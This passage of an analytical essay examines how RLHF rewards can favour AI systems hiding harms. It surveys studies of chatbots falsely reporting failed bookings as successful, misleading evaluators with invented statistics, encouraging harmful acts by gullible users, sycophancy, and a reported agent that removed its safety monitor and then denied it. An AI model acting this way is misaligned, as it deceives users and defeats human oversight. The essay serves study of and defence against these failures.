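Reported corruption scores −2 on every theory. Silence scores higher when 3.5 × (1 − h) is less than 2, which means the developer's credence in hedonism, h, is above 3/7, or about 43%. A developer who thinks hedonism is more likely false than true can therefore still end up with a target that favours hiding the damage.

Judging by the PhilPapers survey, few philosophers are that confident of hedonism. A small chance of discovery also makes a large difference. If there is a 10% chance that someone will eventually feel a loss of 10, silent corruption scores −1 under hedonism, and the reward signal favours silence only when h, the credence in hedonism, is above 60%. At a 20% chance, the signal doesn't favour silence at any value of h.

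These results assume that one point means the same thing in every theory, which is hard to defend. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten doesn't change which option that theory ranks higher, but it changes the average across theories a great deal. Which option has the higher average depends on each theory's score for silence minus its score for disclosure, which is +2 for hedonism, −1 for the desire theory and −2 for the list. If the list's points are worth ten times as much, its −2 becomes −20, and silence has the higher average only when h is above 84%. If hedonism's points are worth ten times as much instead, silence has the higher average when h is above 7%.

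The theories don't specify how many points of false belief equal a point of distress. One possible solution is to rescale each theory's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. With the three policies of logging errors, discarding them and not attempting the move, the gap is 1 for the desire theory and the list but 2 for hedonism. Halving hedonism's scores raises the threshold from 43% to 60%. However, the scale now depends on which options are available. Adding a disastrous fourth policy that scores worse on one theory than on the others would change the threshold again, even though nobody would choose that policy.

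Another solution is to weight each theory's preference by our credence in the theory and ignore how strong the preference is. Silence is then favoured only if the theories that prefer it have more than half the total credence. This avoids comparing points between theories, but it treats a slight preference the same as an overwhelming one.

The exercise is still useful, because a developer can try several exchange rates and see whether the decision changes. If disclosure wins at every reasonable rate, the problem of comparing theories doesn't matter for that decision. Otherwise, the developer should at least know that the reward depends on a made-up exchange rate.

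### Correcting for what the overseer believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and people who thought it had grasped the ball praised it. Ordinary training credits that praise to what the hand actually did. A developer who knew what the viewers believed could credit it to grasping instead.

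How much can a developer recover this way? Suppose that the developer knows the overseer's belief B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function, G̃, fits all of the comparisons exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

Here c is a constant, so it never affects which policy is best. G′ is any change to the return that comes from changing the rewards of individual states and that, under the overseer's belief, averages to zero for every observation. The paper calls the set of all such changes the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the developer can learn everything they need from the comparisons.

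The archive shows what an ambiguity looks like. At p = 0.2, the owner's ratings of an empty log reveal only an average:

0.2 × (silent corruption) + 0.8 × (no attempt) = −0.6

This equation holds if silent corruption scores −3 and no attempt scores 0, but also if they score +5 and −2. An assistant trained on the second pair would try to corrupt photos silently. More ratings of empty logs can't rule out the second pair. The owner can rule it out by also rating a case in which she can see the archive untouched on the old drive. That rating fixes the score for no attempt at 0, so silent corruption must score −3.

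Lang and colleagues tried the method in four small simulations where they knew the overseer's belief. Two use the example in which a system can hide a failed installation. In the other two, the system installs a second package, and success is silent unless the system produces a long log that the overseer would rather not read.

| What the overseer makes of a log with no news | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models her belief |
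|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Still hides errors |
| 90% chance of a hidden failure, when the job will probably fail | Attempts the job to prove its honesty | Leaves it alone, which is best |
| 90% chance of a quiet success | Skips the job | Installs the package quietly, which is best |
| 10% chance of a quiet success | Installs the package with a long log | Installs the package quietly, which is best |

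Modelling the overseer's belief repaired three of the four cases. In one of the three, where the system learned to leave the job alone, the ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. The fourth case, which was not repaired, is the one most like the photo archive. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was ready to suppress errors, so the overseer's choices also fit a return function with a large bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed. A system that pursues this bonus will also hide its failures. Lang and colleagues also describe a case where some of the return functions that fit the comparisons lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

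A developer will know the owner's belief only approximately. If the ambiguity is zero, Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only proportionately small errors in the inferred return, but a small error may still change the decision. Suppose that the owner's p is really 0.2 and the developer thinks it is 0.4. The developer sees her rate empty logs at −0.6, divides by 0.4, and concludes that silent corruption scores only −1.5. This is better than −2 for reported corruption, so the corrected reward favours silence. Any estimate of p above 0.3 has this effect. Overestimating the owner's suspicion is the dangerous error, because the developer then takes her mild ratings to mean that she only mildly disapproves of silent corruption.

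Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states on a computer, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, the broader properties people care about. The true return is the sum of a behaviour's features, each multiplied by how much the overseer values it. Her rating is the same sum over the features she believes the behaviour has.

In one example, an evaluator rates pieces of code. One piece works but contains a security vulnerability that she misses, and she notices no vulnerabilities in the others. Her ratings contain no information about how much she minds vulnerabilities, so a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the data as well as the true one. Adding a single piece of code in which she spots a vulnerability solves the problem, even though she still misses the first one.

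To see why, suppose she gives the code with the missed vulnerability +2 because it works, and gives otherwise similar code −3 because she spots the vulnerability in it. The vulnerability must then be worth −5. If the developer knows what she noticed in each case, the code she scored at +2 should also get −3.

This is the paper's most useful result for unnoticed harms in general. An overseer has to catch some instances of a harm, but not all of them. A developer could apply the result by deliberately including archives that are visibly damaged. It can't be used to infer how bad a harm is if no rater ever recognises it.

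Lang and Forré also show that the developer doesn't need the overseer's exact list of features. A richer model of her beliefs is enough if it can represent her true return and her ratings together and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from a large language model, since researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple patterns in such a model's internal activity. The developer would fit a reward to the model's internal activity when it is given only what the overseer saw, then apply that reward to its activity when it is given the full record.

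This is easiest when the overseer lacks information, as with the discarded error messages. It is harder when she sees everything but doesn't understand it, because the language model may understand it. Lang and Forré consider prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They concede that a model told to imitate a person's mistakes may still represent the truth internally. The whole scheme is an untested proposal. Another possibility is to ask the system what happened, but this depends on getting an honest answer.

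### When a good assistant withholds information

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that hiding information isn't always a sign of a bad reward. They study an assistant that has the same goals as the person it helps, though only the person knows at the start what those goals are. Each may see things that the other can't. The assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

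Such an assistant often has good reason to be open. In one example, it tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, with a 50% chance of success. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, for an expected value of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this sometimes reveals its own failure. Unlike in the photo archive, where the log affected only the rating, the log here affects what the person does next, and the assistant shares the payoff.

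Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant sees nothing that the person can't see, at least one best pair of policies involves no such interference. Interference can be the best policy when the assistant knows something it can't tell her. Suppose she asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it can only remove entries from the list, it should remove the ones that won't work. The incentive disappears if it can tell her which version to install, although Emmons and colleagues point out that messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

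A less comfortable example is an assistant that misleads a person to learn what she wants. She is choosing between two nearly identical computers, and the assistant makes one look like a different type to find out which type she prefers, so that it can make better choices for her later. By the standard of shared goals, this can be the best thing to do if she always picks whatever looks best at the moment. Most people would still call it a trick, and a desire theorist could add that she wanted to know what she was choosing between. The assistant no longer has this incentive if she can tell it what she prefers.

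The assistant may also withhold details to make a decision easier. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the right setting, and a long manual also gives its value. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, using the same sigmoid formula as RLHF with β = 1. With the summary, the user compares an expected 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98% of the time, and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she learns half the time that the right setting is worth only 1, and then she chooses wrongly 27% of the time, which lowers her overall average to 3.86. The benefit of withholding the details is small and depends on this model of error.

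They also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, one visible to her and the other sometimes visible to the assistant, which could hide products from her. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding products only did harm. The more information it had, the more it gained from hiding some, though hiding too many left her little chance to use her own information. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect choosing for her. This is a good result by the simulation's measure, but a list theorist who counts autonomy as part of welfare would want to subtract something for her loss of choice.

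A developer who finds that an assistant withholds information therefore has to ask why, and it helps to look at the whole policy, not only at a single action. Removing versions from a list gives the person less information if she doesn't know why they are missing, but if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the ones that won't work, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies for the assistant and the person that avoids interference at the level of the whole policy, provided that the person plays her part optimally.

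They suggest that assistants could tell users when they withhold something and let users override it. An assistant that moves a photo archive might reasonably hide 300 harmless warnings about file dates, as long as the owner knows about the filter and can turn it off. She could then infer from an empty log that nothing serious had gone wrong. If the filter also removed messages about corrupted photos, explaining it to her would raise p to 1 whenever she saw an empty log after an attempted move, and the assistant would lose the rating it had gained by hiding those messages.

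## Checking whether ratings have drifted away from welfare

A developer can't tell from ratings alone whether an empty log means that nothing serious happened, so she has to check them against other evidence. For some tasks, she can get the right answers and compare the ratings with them. She can also look separately at the users most likely to reward bad behaviour, have someone other than the user judge real conversations, or study other developers' accounts of what went wrong.

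### Comparing ratings with known answers

A developer who knows which answers are right can count how many wrong ones overseers approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this count for two small language models, before and after RLHF.

One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

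For each task, the researchers took 250 questions and hired people to judge the answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgements and did not tell them which version of the model they were judging.

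| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

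Approval rose in all three training runs, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. On those questions, approval rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading run and 18.3 in programming, so evaluators approved about 60% more wrong answers than before. When Wen and colleagues trained on the known answers instead, the models gave more correct answers and their wrong ones misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

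Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that readers found convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied on running a few tests. In one example, its code passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's code passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find. Evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540.

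The same arguments and programs could fool a developer who reads a few samples. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing (50%) on the model trained with RLHF.

These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they seem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the passages to about 480 tokens. When they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the effect, it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened passages. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Training could therefore improve little except persuasiveness. When they repeated the original procedure, the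 trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model that could take in whole passages. They let it reason before answering and showed the passages to the reward model too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages from the reward model's input and shortened them again for the language model, the language model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the difference, but the newer model or the added reasoning must explain some of it.

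They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. In the programming run, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, since overseers can't check every long source. That is a fair defence of the reward model, but a developer would have no reason to hide the passage from the system she is training. The experiment still supports a narrower result that fits Lang and colleagues' theory. If the reward can't depend on the truth, training improves whatever the reward does depend on, and people may then approve more wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in commercial training.

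Later work supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased misleading language, including paltering (using true statements to give a false impression), although part of the evidence comes from a simulated marketplace. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which people's comparisons bias the reward and that bias changes the model's behaviour. These conditions could help a developer check the comparisons for problems before training on them.

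Known answers are most useful for delayed harms, because the developer can find a bug today that would have crashed the user's program months later. They can also expose concealment. For example, a developer could deliberately damage some test archives, have the assistant move them, and see how people rate its account of the job. But there are no known answers for personal decisions such as whether to leave a husband or forgive a brother.

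### Harm confined to a few users

A system may behave well with most people and badly with the few who reward bad behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this result in simulations. The researchers repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

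In one set of conversations, a simulated user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which is a clear case of deceptive inflation. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book, or discouraged the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

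Some harmful behaviour gets good ratings only from certain users, unlike hidden errors, which any user can miss. In another set of conversations, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users facing temptations such as drugs, theft or violence. Williams and colleagues divided them into independent users and users who were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Only the second group rated harmful encouragement well. Even when that group made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

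Averages hide this pattern. Suppose that, after training, a chatbot gives harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with the susceptible 2% of users, and never to anyone else. Harmful advice then appears in 1.8% of all conversations. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 16% chance of finding no harmful advice, and if she finds one or two cases, she may dismiss them as accidents.

Average ratings are even less helpful, because the susceptible users like the advice. If their approval rises from 40% to 90%, overall approval goes up by one percentage point. Ratings broken down by group would look even better, since the users being harmed would show the greatest improvement. The developer has to compare what the chatbot tells each group, using a judge who doesn't share the group's tastes.

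Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to reveal the problem. Even chatbots trained with only susceptible users often scored about the same as before, and when susceptible users were 2% of the total, the scores did not differ. This is probably because the benchmark questions lack the hints that trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which would have falsely reassured a developer.

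Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about success and learned instead to steer people away from booking, which is harder to recognise as harmful. Reading the chatbot's reasoning was no more reliable, because when the researchers gave it a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

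A more promising test is to keep the user's message the same and change only the description of the user. If an independent user is told to call a friend before he takes anything, and a dependent one is told that a small dose will help, the developer has found the targeting, even if dependent users are rare. She should start from conversations like those used in training, since others may lack the relevant hints, but outside auditors usually don't have such conversations. Even with them, nobody can be sure they varied the right detail.

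The study's users were all simulated, and the researchers instructed them to reward harmful advice. It therefore shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit people who reward such advice, but not how many of those people exist. Models from another family, Gemma-2, including one several times larger than the original chatbot, also learned harmful behaviour. The risk is lower when paid contractors supply the ratings, because the system usually has no information about who will rate it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

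Looking at small groups can reveal delayed harms, such as an addiction the user will regret in a year, and harms to third parties, such as a shopkeeper's losses after the chatbot encouraged someone to rob the shop.

### Judging real conversations

A developer can learn what happens outside simulations by having someone other than the user judge real conversations. Sharma and colleagues studied thumbs ratings and also examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

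The researchers needed a standard other than approval, so they counted a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each of these. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's.

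Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Software accounted for around 40% of use, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks for advice on her marriage.

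When severe cases are this rare, small grading errors matter. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The figures also come from one company's chatbot, and other chatbots may do better or worse.

Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some users who had come to believe in conspiracies ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or sent confrontational messages, and some lost money. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. In contrast, people who had sent messages that Claude drafted often regretted it immediately, and some complained that "it wasn't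 me".

Regret is a poor guide to how much harm has occurred. The researchers looked at single conversations, so they could identify a regretted action only if the user expressed regret in that conversation. They would not have counted someone who sent the message, lost a friend and never came back.

Users gave above-average approval to conversations in which they handed over decisions, but this doesn't prove that they failed to notice a harm. Sharma and colleagues mention that people may have a lasting desire to defer. A person who asks a chatbot to choose between two job offers, and is glad to have the matter settled, may know exactly what she is giving up. Each thumbs up also applies to a whole conversation, so the user may have been approving a useful answer that came before the problem.

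Trends are hard to interpret too. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. Claude may have become worse in this respect, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. People may also have had less reason to rate technical answers as Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones.

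Users' approval doesn't feed directly into training. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples, up to 32 per prompt, and the share of disempowering answers among those selected stayed roughly the same. The reward model didn't favour such answers, even though users seemed to like them, but it didn't make them less common either.

An independent judge can catch harms in the transcript that the user doesn't notice. These include risks to third parties, because the distorted beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. If a chatbot tells a woman that her sister is a narcissist, the sister gives no rating, but a judge can see that the chatbot had no grounds for the diagnosis. A judge who reads only transcripts would not find the corrupted photos, though, unless the assistant mentioned them.

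### Developers' reports

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failed update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Afterwards, the chatbot flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

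OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the candid one. The candid answer gets the higher combined score as long as the thumbs signal has less than two-thirds of the main signal's weight. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

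The account doesn't establish how much of the damage came from the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's own checks failed to prevent the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward. A trial like this will miss the same harms as the training did. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. It has since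 promised to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the numbers look good.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that an agent had removed a safety monitor and then falsely denied doing so. The company said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

Other developers can learn from reports like these about forms of concealment they hadn't thought to test for. The reports are a poor guide to how common concealment is, because a developer has to discover an incident and then choose to publish it. If a company has published no reports, outsiders can't tell whether it had no incidents, missed them or kept them private. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws wouldn't cover OpenAI's recent incidents, though the EU's AI Act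 may require developers to report serious ones.

### Which findings count as harms

None of these checks can show that an unfelt loss is a harm without a theory of welfare. For example, Wen and colleagues compared approval with correctness, so they counted wrong answers that a hedonist wouldn't call harms if nobody suffered from them.

Sharma and colleagues' standard comes closer to a theory of welfare. It counts inaccurate beliefs whether or not anyone suffers from them, much as an objective list would if it included knowledge and autonomy. But it leaves out some things that other theories include, such as whether the world is as a person wants it to be. Suppose a woman knows that her husband is unfaithful, and she judges the situation and acts on it according to her own values. She isn't disempowered by their definition, but a desire theorist would still count the affair as a loss.

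The results of an audit can depend heavily on the choice of theory. Suppose a developer audits 10,000 conversations and finds 100 users who came away with a false belief. Thirty of them later suffer because of it. Eighty, including those thirty, had wanted to know the truth, and the other twenty didn't care. A hedonist counts 30 harmed users, and might weigh their suffering against the pleasure others got from their false beliefs. A desire theorist counts 80, and a list theorist who values knowledge for its own sake counts 100. A larger audit would make each figure more precise, but the three theories would still disagree as much.

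The developer can't settle the matter by asking the users who never suffered whether they mind, because she would have to tell them that their belief is false, and some would then be upset about something that had never bothered them. She could ask other people in advance whether they would want to know, but she would learn only what they want, which a hedonist would say isn't the same as what is good for them. Before she sees the results, she should decide which of the three figures she is trying to reduce, because afterwards she will be tempted to choose the lowest.

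## Delaying the rating until the consequences are known

When overseers rate too early to notice a harm, a developer can ask them again later. This is often too slow. The owner of the coffee machine would have to wait eight months for the seals to fail, and the developer may have replaced the assistant by then. It may also be wrong to let people act on bad advice just to collect their complaints. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates the consequences instead of waiting for them.

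### How hindsight simulation works

A user asks the assistant for advice and decides what to do. A simulator, usually a separate model, then predicts what follows from her decision, such as whether the television she bought has the feature she needed. She gives her rating after seeing the prediction. The rest of training is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Only the chatbot can see the product details. Television A costs $1,860 and C costs $1,438, and both have 8K resolution. B costs $1,010, and its listing doesn't give the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, so the customer chose B. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

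The two kinds of rating depend on different predictions:

immediate rating = expected benefit, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight rating = expected benefit, given what the simulator predicts from her decision

The chatbot's answer affects what the customer believes, so it can raise an immediate rating by giving her false hopes. The simulator doesn't take the answer as input. The chatbot can still influence which television she buys, but praising the television can't make the purchase turn out better in the simulation.

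This helps even if the simulator makes mistakes. Suppose B in fact lacks 8K resolution, and the simulator gets a television's resolution wrong one time in five. A customer then sees a good outcome 80% of the time after buying C and 20% of the time after buying B. Recommending C earns better ratings on average, and nothing the chatbot says about B changes the 20%. With immediate ratings, a customer who believed the chatbot would be delighted to save $428.

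Consistent mistakes by the simulator are more dangerous than random ones. If it always overrates one brand, the chatbot can learn to steer customers towards that brand. Hiding the chatbot's answer from the simulator prevents the chatbot from creating errors, but not from exploiting existing ones.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a rater can miss if the simulation stops after N steps. The part of the future she doesn't see can change the comparison between two behaviours by at most

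γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

The rewards are those possible in a single step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards differ by at most 1, the limit is 9 with N = 0, about 1.1 with N = 20 and 0.05 with N = 50. A long enough simulation therefore brings the rater's choices as close as the developer likes to those of someone who sees the whole future. The result assumes that later steps matter less and that the rater's preferences stay the same, and it doesn't cover mistakes within the simulated period.

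### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models to advise customers, using 10,000 comparisons for each kind of task. A larger model played the customers, simulated the consequences and gave the ratings. Each customer had one essential requirement and could buy one of three products or nothing.

The researchers measured how well each customer really did, which they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so one who bought television A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

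Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. The table gives the final results for one of the models, with satisfaction also converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with the larger model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

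An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that failed their requirement, and they were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. Hindsight made the average positive even with the weaker simulator, but 0.18 is only a little better than buying nothing. Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same contrast between the two kinds of training.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

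| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings hardly differed, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. After buyers learned one more fact, the ratings differed by more than a point.

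This is good evidence that hindsight exposes false claims about a product, but the test was easy. Nobody spent their own money or lived with a television. Buyers also learned the fact that mattered most to the true utility score, so the second rating was bound to follow that score fairly closely. In ordinary life, a developer rarely knows in advance which fact will matter.

Both hindsight training and ordinary RLHF used only shopping conversations, but hindsight training may also have made the chatbot more honest in general. On a set of tests for false statements, the chatbot's average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after ordinary RLHF.

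### Well-being weeks after a conversation

In several recent trials, researchers waited to measure real consequences. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal for some people, and colder and more formal for others. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. After the month, people with the warmer versions had no better emotional or social health than people with the colder ones.

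A developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated how much people liked the warmer chatbot after a month. Asking about helpfulness would have misled the developer less than asking about engagement, because people never found the warmer versions more helpful overall, and this judgement stayed stable. But asking about helpfulness won't always work. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people also found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful, despite its social harm.

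Asking people later whether they want more can also mislead. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. Overall, 23% of participants became more attached to their chatbot while liking it less. A developer who treated the wish to continue as a sign of benefit would have counted these people as successes.

In a UK AI Security Institute trial, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice.

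Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Measuring well-being only immediately afterwards would therefore have made the advice look harmful, when it was neither better nor worse for people than the chat. Talking about a problem may just be less pleasant, and a reward based on users' mood right after the conversation would train an assistant to steer them away from their problems.

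At the follow-up, people who had followed the advice rated it about one point more helpful on a five-point scale than people who had not. This doesn't prove that the advice worked, because the difference was just as large in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. Perhaps people who act on advice are already prepared to make changes, or they say what they think the researchers want to hear. A later rating records how people feel after the consequences, but a developer also needs a control group to estimate how they would have felt without the advice.

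The trial tested one conversation, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful answers, so it can't establish that unfiltered advice is safe. Its average result also doesn't apply to every system. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a purpose-built system at several universities, found small improvements in students' loneliness and sense of belonging over time, compared with a control group.

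Longer studies tend to lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, in which sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being. Only 439 people answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected for the missing answers statistically. A reward based on late ratings would face the same problem, since the people a system has harmed most may be the least willing to answer again. The survey also did not assign people to use the service, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

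People's judgments of a system can change within a few days. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Participants' sense of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. A rating from the first conversation may therefore be a poor predictor of one from the fifth.

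### Informed and autonomous satisfaction

In a hindsight rating, people say whether they are still satisfied once they know more. This is close to the theory of welfare that Sumner (1996) defends in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*. He rejects both hedonism and desire theories, and holds that a person's life goes well if she is happy with it and her happiness is authentic. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains that authentic happiness must be informed and autonomous. It is informed if no new information would change the person's assessment of the parts of her life that matter to her. To be autonomous, it can't be the product of coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. People in terrible circumstances may report satisfaction only because they never had a chance to form their own standards, which is why Sumner adds the autonomy condition.

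The deceived businessman's happiness fails the first condition while he doesn't know the truth. If he finds out, he might say that his life was a farce or that it was great anyway. For Sumner, either answer settles how well his life went during the deception. *Authentic Happiness* (Bognar 2010) argues that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism, which seems plausible given that the businessman is free to choose either answer.

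Hindsight simulation applies the first condition to a small decision. The customer learns what the chatbot got wrong, and her new rating replaces the old one. The method doesn't test whether her satisfaction is autonomous, and judging a television is very different from judging how her life is going.

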